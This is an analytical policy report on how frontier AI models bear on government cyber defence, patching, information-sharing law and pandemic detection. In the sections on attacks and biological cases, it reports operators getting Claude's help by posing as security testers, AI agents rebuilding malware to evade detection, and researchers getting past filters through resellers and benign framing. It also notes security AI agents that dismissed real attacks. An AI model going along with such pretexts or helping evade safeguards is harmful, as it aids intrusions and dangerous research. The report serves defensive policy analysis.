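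An agency with its own model can still benefit from scanning software it has bought. If it finds a serious flaw, it can disconnect the affected system or block the route an attacker would use while it waits for the supplier's fix. It can also show the supplier a working exploit, which is harder to dismiss than a general warning. But many suppliers do not let customers see their source code, so the agency will often have less information to test with than the supplier does.

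Open-source software may have no supplier to pay. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage bug reports. Governments could do the same for the open-source code they depend on. Paying an engineer to write patches would address the shortage that maintainers describe, but more scanning would add to their queue of bug reports.

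With cloud services, the provider patches its own servers, while the agency has to choose safe settings and check that the provider does its job. Edwards (2026), in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*, reports that auditors found gaps in monitoring and contracts. The auditors recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration review what providers send them, collect activity logs and write agreements that define how to measure and enforce a provider's performance.

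Suppliers that use AI well will also send their customers more patches. In the spring, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its monthly number of patches to keep growing. A government's protection then depends on how many of these patches its agencies can install.

### How long organisations take to install patches

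The best broad figures on patch installation come from before models like Mythos existed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Its patching figures concern flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. These should be the easiest flaws to triage, since attackers are already known to have used them.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix such a flaw completely, up from 32 days the year before. They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The other 74% stayed at least partly open, so the 43-day median presumably covers only completed fixes.

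Workload may explain much of the decline. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median number of catalogued flaws each had to patch rose from 11 to 16. Multiplying these medians by the shares fixed (38% of 11 and 26% of 16) gives about 4.2 complete repairs per organisation in both years. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall percentage, but it is what one would expect if organisations could install only a fairly fixed number of patches and fell further behind as the list grew.

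These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much protection comes from reporting flaws in open-source software. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. If users installed 26% of those patches, the share of catalogued flaws that organisations fixed in 2025, they would have closed only about 3% of the reported flaws on their systems. The true figure could be higher, because some programs update themselves, or lower, because most of these flaws have no known attacks and users have less reason to hurry.

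Verizon's median covers all kinds of organisation. Britain reported eight days with its central monitoring service, which suggests that a government can do better.

### Whether agencies carry out instructions

The US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered 102 federal civilian agencies to adopt a set of safeguards for cloud services by 20 June 2025. These were simple changes that needed no AI, such as turning off outdated login methods and requiring a second proof of identity besides the password. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security later audited the results, and ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that 88 of the 102 agencies missed the deadline.

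Forty agencies had also missed an earlier deadline, in February, to submit a complete list of their cloud accounts, and 53 had not installed the required assessment tools everywhere by April. CISA had run more than 80 sessions to explain the requirements and given hands-on help to 17 organisations. The inspector general found that CISA had no legal power to make the others comply.

The figure of 88 may make the agencies look worse than they were, since SC Media's *Federal agencies fail to meet cloud security directive deadline* describes the failure as not implementing all the mandatory policies. An agency that missed one setting would count the same as one that had changed nothing. But 76% were still not fully compliant the following February, eight months after the deadline. Implementing the policies did not require discovering a new flaw or waiting for a supplier's patch, so a better model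 would not have removed the main obstacle.

In June 2026, CISA issued another directive, BOD 26-04, which requires civilian agencies to fix flaws by deadlines that depend on the risk. This is a sensible response to a growing list of flaws. As with the directive on cloud safeguards, though, CISA can report agencies that miss the deadlines but cannot force them to act.

Agencies also need to know which devices they have. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes an audit of 22 civilian agencies and their connected devices, from office sensors to the equipment that controls buildings. By September 2026, 15 agencies had an initial inventory, up from three in December 2024, but only seven had met all the requirements. The original deadline was September 2024. When the housing department installed a new system for tracking hardware, it found more than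 160 connected devices that the old system had not reported.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government hopes to manage the large number of reports with Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse that CISA helps to run. Its legal basis is section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), the section gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The Treasury had to consult the national cyber director, CISA and the NSA. The White House announced Gold Eagle's launch on 14 July.

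A report passes through Gold Eagle in several steps:

1. Gold Eagle takes in vulnerability reports in bulk, including those that AI tools have produced.
2. It helps staff to validate the reports and merges those that describe the same flaw.
3. A report that meets the standards for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center runs and CISA already used.
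4. In VINCE, the finder, the supplier and the coordinators deal with one another directly. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center use a shared method to sort cases by urgency.

Only the first two steps are new. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated disclosure since 1988 and has run VINCE since 2020. ExecutiveGov reported in August, when the software became available, that CISA describes Gold Eagle as a supplement to the work that companies and other researchers already do.

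Merging duplicate reports could save maintainers work. Anthropic had to remove many duplicates from its own reports, and duplicates will become more common as more organisations scan the same popular programs with similar models. If five companies find the same flaw, a shared clearinghouse can send the maintainer a single report. It could also identify flaws that someone has already patched.

Gold Eagle can do less about the next stage, which is fixing the flaws. If it validates reports faster, more confirmed flaws will reach maintainers, who already had more than 4,000 reports from Anthropic alone with no known patch. The executive order also gave the clearinghouse a role in prioritising repairs and distributing patches, but someone still has to write each patch, and system owners have to install it.

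Officials made much larger promises at the launch, including patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that such promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch or protect first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). The National Law Review objected that the government had launched Gold Eagle without explaining how companies could take part, how it would protect confidential reports or how it would set priorities. The main legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September. A supplier with an unpatched flaw has good reason to want these questions answered before it tells the government about the flaw.

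In July the White House announced that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities. In late October, according to MeriTalk, CISA's Jay Gazlay said the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system sorting them first. Official statements so far don't report how many flaws were validated, duplicates removed or patches installed, so there is no basis yet for crediting Gold Eagle with better protection.

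GitLab (2026), which sells software for developers, cites a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities for 2026. The expected hundreds of thousands of cases would be several times that number, though many would presumably be duplicates or false alarms. GitLab also describes a four-year strategy that CISA published on 26 October, with an implementation plan due within 180 days. That deadline falls in late April 2027, about a year after Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview and past the end of the ten-month planning range for the defenders' lead time.

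### Which flaws can wait

If Gazlay is right that agencies can leave most vulnerabilities unpatched, the low repair rates may be less alarming than they look. A clearinghouse could then succeed by sending agencies a short list of flaws to fix and not acting on most reports.

Anthropic's figures give this some support. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 14% of the reported flaws rated high or critical but only about 2% of the others (22 of 1,066), so they were already putting the more serious flaws first. In a later set, Claude rated nine in ten flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only about half that highly. Some of the apparently dangerous flaws in the backlog are therefore minor.

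But 86% of the flaws rated high or critical still had no known patch in May. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers had already used. That is more troubling for Gazlay's approach, because he wants agencies to prioritise those flaws. Better triage would help only if agencies used the time it saved to finish fixing them.

Gazlay adds the condition that agencies keep full inventories of their technology and require suppliers to list the components in their products, so that staff can tell whether they run a vulnerable program and whether an attacker can reach it. Fifteen of the 22 agencies in the GAO's audit had not met all the inventory requirements for connected devices. Until these agencies meet them, they cannot be sure that a flaw they have decided to ignore isn't in a device exposed to the internet.

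## What records of attacks and shared warnings show

How much a government gains from using a frontier model to find software flaws depends on how attackers break in. If attackers mostly use flaws that nobody else knows about, the government can protect systems by finding those flaws first, but better discovery will prevent few attacks if they mostly use stolen passwords or old flaws that already have patches.

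### How attackers usually get in

In August 2026 CISA published a review of vulnerabilities for the US fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (October 2023 to September 2025). According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), most compromises in that period came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for exposed systems with known flaws. They did not need zero-days or advanced skills. A better model would have done little to help find flaws that were already public.

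Many of the flaws also came from old kinds of programming mistake. In CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 41.5% of the entries involve types of error that have appeared on a standard list of the 25 worst nearly every year since 2019. SecurityBrief US gives the same percentage for errors that experts called "unforgivable" almost two decades ago. Programmers have long known how to avoid these errors. CISA wants software makers to eliminate whole types of error during development, which would also remove flaws that nobody has found yet. For some large programs, that means spending years rewriting code in a safer language.

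The review is a limited guide to the future for two reasons. It includes only compromises that somebody noticed, and a state-backed team with a zero-day is harder to notice than a criminal who scans the whole internet. It also ends before Mythos Preview. CISA's notice in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates* presents the review as a baseline from before AI-enabled discovery became widespread.

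Later evidence is more limited. According to MeriTalk, Jay Gazlay said in October 2026 that intruders still rely on familiar methods. This is consistent with the earlier evidence, but he gave no count.

### Attacks that used AI

The GAO's November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity includes two recent cases from industry reporting. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker got into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, because the owners used weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. In June, an attacker built a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious code against different security products and looked for ways to avoid detection. GAO treats AI mainly as a way to magnify traditional attacks.

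The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

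Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The group relied mostly on freely available testing tools, so Claude mainly contributed the work of a team. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

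Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a group's methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and often tricked people into approving a sign-in. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it.

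Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, used AI to search apps and code for exposed passwords and access keys. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used AI agents to look for previously unknown vulnerabilities, even while its members were away. The group found several in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

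The right-hand column of this table is a judgement about which defence would have helped most:

| Attack | Main way in | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical compromises in CISA's review | Known flaws in exposed systems | Installing patches, or taking systems offline |
| Low-skilled attacker, February 2026 | Stolen and weak passwords | A second proof of identity |
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Flaws found by AI, then stolen passwords | Scanning by the systems' owners, and faster detection |
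| Russian espionage group | Deceptive sign-ins and malware | Stronger logins and detection of unusual behaviour |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Exposed passwords and keys | Searching code for keys and replacing them |
| Chinese-speaking group | New flaws in security products | Discovery and repair by the product's maker |

The last case in the table fits the proponents' argument best, because the maker could have used a similar model to find and fix the same flaws before the group found them. But the group used generally available models, so the maker could have started looking without special access. A government agency with special access would still have had to ask the maker for a patch. Attackers used generally available models in every cyber case in Anthropic's 2026 report, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, its most capable models.

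In most of the other cases, finding new software flaws would have done little to stop the attacker. Anthropic argues that AI poses a greater danger by making every stage of an attack faster and easier to repeat than by producing exploits. If so, governments need to speed up their work on detection, logins and recovery as well as their search for flaws. Finding flaws could matter more as more criminals copy the Chinese-speaking group's methods, because new flaws would then become easier to find and use.

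Several groups also stole access to AI models. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking roughly thirty AI companies in four days. An agency's account for a restricted model would be an obvious target for such groups.

### Cases that developers miss

AI developers can publish only the misuse they catch, and they choose which of those cases to describe. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

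A broader Anthropic study draws on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This figure covers only the people Anthropic caught. Someone who asks Claude to write malware is presumably easier to catch than someone who asks it to polish a deceptive email, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer will not appear in any developer's records.

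The true number of AI-assisted attacks must be higher than the published number, and the average attack is probably less impressive than the published ones. Nobody can calculate from published reports what share of all attacks involve AI, or whether that share is rising.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its 2025 espionage report argues that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". The report includes no technical traces, such as server addresses, that outsiders could use to check its account. The 2026 report is easier to check because it lists traces for several groups. Two months before that report, Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods, which delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi.

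A less selective record of attacks may begin in 2027. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a US rule that will require many companies in 16 critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Companies will report incidents because they were harmed, whether or not an AI developer noticed anything, but they often will not know whether the attacker used AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a bill to create a board at CISA that would investigate the causes of major incidents, including attacks linked to AI.

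### Warnings from developers to governments

An AI developer can see attackers using its service, sometimes before their victims notice anything. According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's investigators get leads from automatic detection, enforcement staff, public sources and "intelligence partners". They work out what the user was doing, ban the accounts and, when relevant, share their findings with governments and other companies.

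In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, while banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. The authorities could receive the warning without Claude, but they needed people to read it, work out who else was at risk and contact them.

CISA's staff cuts have left fewer people for this work. However, MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the agency has added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects to hire over 400 more.

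Anthropic's 2026 report also includes five biological cases, which show both the value and the limits of such warnings. The company withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries. It describes the researchers as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute that would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators found that the request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that hid the users' locations, and informed other AI developers and government authorities.

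The platform's operator returned within days. It then began using other companies' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the output. Anthropic was still banning accounts when it published the report, which does not describe any government action in this case.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how a dangerous type of bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to weaker ones, and Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave little help beyond routine analysis and planning. In the third case, a customer of another hidden reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The filter did not stop the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus.

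The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and most of the work went ahead because Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons. The company banned the accounts in all five cases, but it specifically mentions telling the authorities only in the first.

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates the evidence. According to the article, Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The cases therefore do not show that anyone prevented a biological attack.

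The records show that a developer can learn about sensitive research that governments might otherwise miss. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful purposes. A health or intelligence agency may be better able than an AI company to judge which ones deserve attention.

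### Classified knowledge in a developer's safeguards

Governments also hold information that developers need. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, knows which technical details are secret and dangerous. An AI company's staff normally cannot know this, even though the company has to stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon.

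Anthropic and the NNSA combined their knowledge to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how they did it:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous.
2. Anthropic used the list to develop the classifier and tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, which avoided the use of private conversations.
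3. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly and helped to refine it.

Anthropic reports that the classifier distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The company has since used it on real conversations with Claude and says early data suggest it works well. The preliminary tests used only a few hundred artificial prompts, so they cannot establish how often the classifier will make mistakes among millions of real users, few of whom want to build a bomb. FedScoop notes that it could flag innocent conversations.

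The classifier runs on Anthropic's service, so the public can benefit even if the NNSA doesn't operate Claude. Other companies can benefit too, since Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

However, the NNSA did use Claude earlier in the partnership. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information, a test they could not safely run on an ordinary public service. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the two partners had worked together for more than a year when they announced the classifier in August 2025.

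This kind of access is narrow. A small group of experts questions the model about one subject and reports its failures to the developer. The model does not have to be available for other work across the nuclear agency, let alone the armed forces.

### The law on sharing information

In the United States, the sharing of cyber warnings depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that tells the government about an attack may fear that customers will sue or that its trade secrets will be released. The Act reduces these risks with privacy protections, an antitrust exemption and confidential treatment of commercial information, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains.

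The Act also directs officials to set up procedures for sharing classified and unclassified warnings with companies. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified threat indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. An indicator might be the address of a server that attackers use. These figures do not measure how many attacks the warnings stopped.

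Congress renewed the Act before it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but only until 11 December. This was the latest of several short extensions. The Act first lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025, and again early in 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

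The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and require the government to be able to share warnings in real time. The Senate had not begun debating the bill when MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* described the proposal in November. As of 23 November, the Act was still due to expire on 11 December, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

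The effect of another lapse is unclear. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the 2025 lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. But that lapse was short, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections, which it later did retroactively. A permanent lapse could do more damage.

The law firm Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that targeted US telecommunications networks. American companies and agencies contained the intruders in the US and shared information with 80 other countries. The firm advises companies on such matters, and it does not compare this response with what those companies and agencies would have done without the Act.

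Industry associations also warned Congress that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on the Act's protections. If they are right, the clearinghouse could be weaker without a lasting law, whichever AI model its staff use.

The Act covers cyber threats, so it presumably would not protect a developer that reports a suspicious virology project. Anthropic's biological cases suggest such reports will become more common.

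### When an agency needs its own model

Some defensive work requires an agency to run a model itself. Suppose a signals-intelligence agency intercepts thousands of messages between members of a ransomware gang. A model could translate them, pick out the intended victims and help analysts warn a hospital before the attack. Sending the messages to an ordinary commercial service could expose the agency's sources, so it would need a model on its own secure systems.

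Activity logs and captured malware present a similar problem of scale. A national cyber centre might receive records from a hundred departments, and an intruder's actions may look harmless in each one. A model that compared all the records could detect the same unusual login in several places. It could also sort new malware samples by how closely they resemble earlier ones, so that specialists could start with the unfamiliar ones.

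Most of the public evidence for these benefits concerns what AI could do. GAO's summary reports that defenders already use generative AI to go through large amounts of network information quickly, but it does not measure how much this helps. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* describes faster detection and automatic countermeasures as potential uses. The National Academies treat AI-driven threat detection and intelligence as a longer-term prospect.

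The US military's Cyber Command got its first dedicated funding for AI in 2026, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The command is trying out commercial models and building systems that let its staff switch between them. This shows that it wants the tools, but not whether they improve defence.

In one real case, investigators at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used it extensively to analyse data from the 2025 espionage campaign. They did not report how much time Claude saved or how often it was wrong. They were also studying activity on their own company's service, so their records were much cleaner than those an agency usually has.

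Measured error rates come from controlled tests, such as the one on a simulated company network. In that test, the rates depended heavily on how the designers organised the model's work. An agency could run a similar test using intrusions it has already confirmed. It could give the earlier logs to analysts with and without a model, then compare how soon each group finds the intruder and how many false alarms it raises. Intelligence agencies may already have such figures, but if they keep them secret, the public cannot tell whether the models have produced earlier warnings or only given analysts more to read.

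## What studies of pandemic detection show

Health agencies hope AI will warn them of outbreaks sooner. It can speed up warnings substantially only if analysis causes much of the delay, because someone still has to collect a sample before a model can analyse it, and officials still have to decide what a worrying result means.

### From a sample to a response

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use the term "detection interval" for the time between a pathogen's emergence and the point when officials know enough to act. The first five stages in this table fall within that interval.

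| Stage | What happens | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Clinics test patients, treatment plants take wastewater, or airports sample travellers | Little, beyond helping to choose sites |
| Sequencing | A laboratory extracts genetic material and reads it in short pieces, called reads | Little, though robots can take over some steps |
| Computational analysis | Software compares the reads with known genomes and flags suspicious ones | Specialised models can look for patterns that ordinary software misses |
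| Human confirmation | Experts decide whether a flagged read is a threat, something harmless or a laboratory error | Frontier models can sort the clear cases |
| Alarm | Someone informs health officials, who decide whether to warn the public | Models could summarise the evidence |
| Response | Officials expand testing, isolate patients and order vaccines | Speed depends mainly on staff, legal powers and supplies |

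SecureBio is a US organisation whose detection team used to be called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. It reports that in March 2026 a wastewater network it belongs to took seven days to get from a sample to a measles warning, its fastest time so far (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio says the OpenAI Foundation has since given it $17.2 million, partly to cut the whole process from fourteen days to three.

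Computing takes up little of that time. *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025) puts conventional analysis at one to two hours per sample, which is at most about 1% of a week. SecureBio's samples are very large and may take longer, but transport, laboratory work and waiting for a person to check the results presumably account for most of the seven days.

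### What an earlier alarm is worth

In the early stages of an outbreak, infections often grow by a fairly constant percentage each day. The benefit of an earlier alarm then follows from a short formula:

**infections at the old alarm date ÷ infections at the new one = 2^(days gained ÷ doubling time)**

Suppose infections double every four days and officials would normally learn of the outbreak when 8,000 people had caught the disease. If the alarm comes twelve days earlier, infections have doubled three fewer times. The total is therefore smaller by a factor of 2³, or eight, so only 1,000 people have caught the disease.

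| Time gained | Factor | Infections when the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8,000 |
| 2 hours | 1.01 | about 7,900 |
| 4 days | 2 | 4,000 |
| 7 days | 3.4 | about 2,400 |
| 11 days | 6.7 | about 1,200 |
| 12 days | 8 | 1,000 |

The two-hour row shows the most that instant computer analysis could add if ordinary software takes two hours. The eleven-day row shows what SecureBio would gain by cutting its process from fourteen days to three.

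An earlier warning helps only if officials respond sooner. If the alarm comes twelve days sooner but officials respond on the same date as before, they still face 8,000 infections. If they spend eight of the twelve days checking the result and arguing about what to do, they face 4,000.

Even a prompt response may not keep the final number of infections eight times lower. If the measures are too weak to stop the growth, the outbreak still reaches the same size, only twelve days later. Hospitals can use that time to prepare, but far more people benefit if officials can still trace and isolate most infected people, which is much easier with 1,000 cases than with 8,000. The gain is also smaller for slower diseases. If infections double every twelve days, an alarm twelve days earlier only halves the number of infections.

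### Programmes that already sequence samples

The largest public set of wastewater metagenomic data comes from CASPER, the US network that SecureBio belongs to. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people.

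The network's results rose and fell with other measurements of COVID-19, influenza and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The network also tracked changing variants of the COVID-19 virus and norovirus. These are good signs that the method works, but scientists already knew what to look for in each case. No new pandemic virus appeared during the two years, so the data cannot show how soon the network would detect one.

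CASPER also covers only thirteen million people, about 4% of the US population. An outbreak that starts elsewhere has to reach one of the 27 sampled areas before CASPER can detect it, and by then it may be much larger than the samples suggest.

SecureBio's measles results show how sensitive sequencing can be. In one case the network detected measles in an area of more than a million people with only one known patient. By March 2026 it had detected the virus 21 times. SecureBio acknowledges that it can't say how reliably the method finds measles without also counting the outbreaks the network missed.

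Sequencing can also rule out a threat. In November 2025 the network found mumps near an international airport. The virus matched neither the strains circulating in the United States nor the American vaccine strain, but it was identical to a vaccine strain used abroad. SecureBio concluded that someone had probably received the vaccine shortly before flying in. A test that only detected mumps would not have shown that the virus came from a vaccine.

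Airports are a good place to look for new viruses because travellers can bring one into a country before local doctors see any cases. SecureBio worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the biotechnology company Ginkgo to compare wastewater from aircraft lavatories with city wastewater. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads from the aircraft, so a laboratory might find a rare one with less sequencing. SecureBio calls this result preliminary.

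The US government plans to expand the CDC's existing Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance programme into a system called Biothreat Radar, which is meant to detect new pathogens with a 24-hour turnaround, according to *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), a white paper from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That turnaround is far faster than CASPER's best time, but it is a target for a programme still awaiting funding.

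SecureBio also takes nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston and sequences them in groups. By March 2026 it had collected more than 16,000 swabs and found four coronaviruses other than the one that causes COVID-19. Swabs often yield nearly complete genomes, which make strains easier to identify, but someone has to collect them in a public place.

### How much sequencing a new virus requires

A virus that few people have caught makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage. A laboratory can find it sooner by sequencing more of each sample, but this costs more. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the added cost in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*.

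Researchers used 481 wastewater samples from four earlier studies and estimated how many people in each area had been infected with each of eleven known viruses at the time. They then used a statistical model to estimate what share of sequencing reads came from a virus when 1% of the population caught it in a week. They counted a virus as detected once the laboratory had seen 100 of its reads in total.

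Their main results follow from simple division:

**reads needed per week = 100 ÷ (virus's share of reads when 1% catch it in a week × target percentage)**

The target percentage is the share of people who have ever caught the virus when the alarm is raised. In the northern Californian data, about 2.4 of every 10 million reads came from the COVID-19 virus when 1% of people caught it in a week. To raise the alarm before more than 1% of people have ever caught such a virus, a laboratory there needs about 420 million reads a week (100 ÷ 0.00000024). Raising the alarm at 0.01% requires a hundred times as many reads.

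The estimated yearly cost of monitoring one site for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 varied enormously:

| Source of the data | Alarm at 1% infected | Alarm at 0.01% infected | Alarm at 0.01%, with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
| Southern California | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
| Ohio | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | No data |

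Grimm and colleagues suspect that the differences come from the sewers, for example how much rainwater they carry, and from how each laboratory prepared its samples. Norovirus, which spreads through faeces, was much cheaper to find. Monitoring one site for it at the 1% target cost $52,200 to $141,000 a year.

Enrichment means using chemical probes to pull the genetic material of chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. The probes in these studies covered about 40 respiratory viruses, including the one that causes COVID-19. They cut the cost of the earlier alarm by more than 95%, but they may make it harder to find viruses they don't cover. Someone engineering a pathogen for an attack could choose one that the probes miss. A government that buys only the cheaper method therefore gets good early warning of familiar diseases but less protection against a catastrophic attack.

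The formula can also be used to compare spending on sequencing with spending on faster processing. Doubling the amount of sequencing brings the alarm forward by one doubling time of the outbreak, or four days in the earlier example. Lowering the target from 1% to 0.01% takes between six and seven doublings, which brings the alarm forward by about 27 days and costs an extra $7.6 million a year at the southern Californian site. A laboratory that cuts its turnaround by eleven days brings the alarm forward by eleven days at every site whose samples it processes, regardless of what the sewage contains.

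CASPER sequences about a billion pairs of reads per sample. If each site sent one such sample a week, and a pair counts as one read, the alarm in the model would come when about 0.4% of people had been infected in northern California and 1.7% in southern California (roughly 4,300 and 17,000 infections in a city of a million). In Ohio the system would never reach 100 reads, because more people would have to catch the virus than live there. CASPER uses newer laboratory methods and may do much better. Its measles result also shows that a few reads can be enough to detect a virus scientists already recognise.

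The estimates are also uncertain because the four studies contained too few reads to measure rare viruses such as influenza well, and because official infection figures were often rough. The calculation covers only the monitored population.

### Which kind of AI does the work

Several kinds of software could be responsible when "AI" is credited in an announcement with detecting outbreaks. Most routine analysis uses conventional programs that match sequencing reads to known genomes and count them. Ordinary statistics can then show whether a virus has become more common than usual for the season.

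Other systems are AI models trained only for biology. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model for pandemic monitoring that learned from more than 1.5 trillion units of genetic code from human wastewater, much as a language model learns from text. *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* addresses a weakness of conventional programs, which can miss a new variant that differs too much from the genomes they compare it with. Success with either kind of model would support investment in biological AI but would not show that a health agency needs a general-purpose frontier model.

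SecureBio's experience comes closest to isolating what a frontier model contributes. Its software flags a small fraction of reads for experts to inspect, but as the network processed more data, the flagged reads threatened to overwhelm the reviewers. SecureBio now gives each flagged read to frontier models, along with notes from its other software, written criteria and access to BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar genetic sequences. The models handle the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

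This reduced the human review load by about 80%, so the same reviewers can handle roughly five times as many flagged reads. The reduction is useful because a backlog at this stage could delay an alarm by days. This defensive use is narrow, since the models are used only on flagged reads and for one kind of question.

The figure doesn't show how often the models wrongly dismiss a read. The security agents that Tsegai and colleagues first tested also left people with fewer alerts to read, but partly because the agents dismissed real attacks. SecureBio is more likely to avoid such errors because it gives its models clear criteria and more limited decisions. It could measure the error rate by adding reads from unusual viruses to the queue without marking them as tests, and by asking experts to recheck a random sample of dismissed reads.

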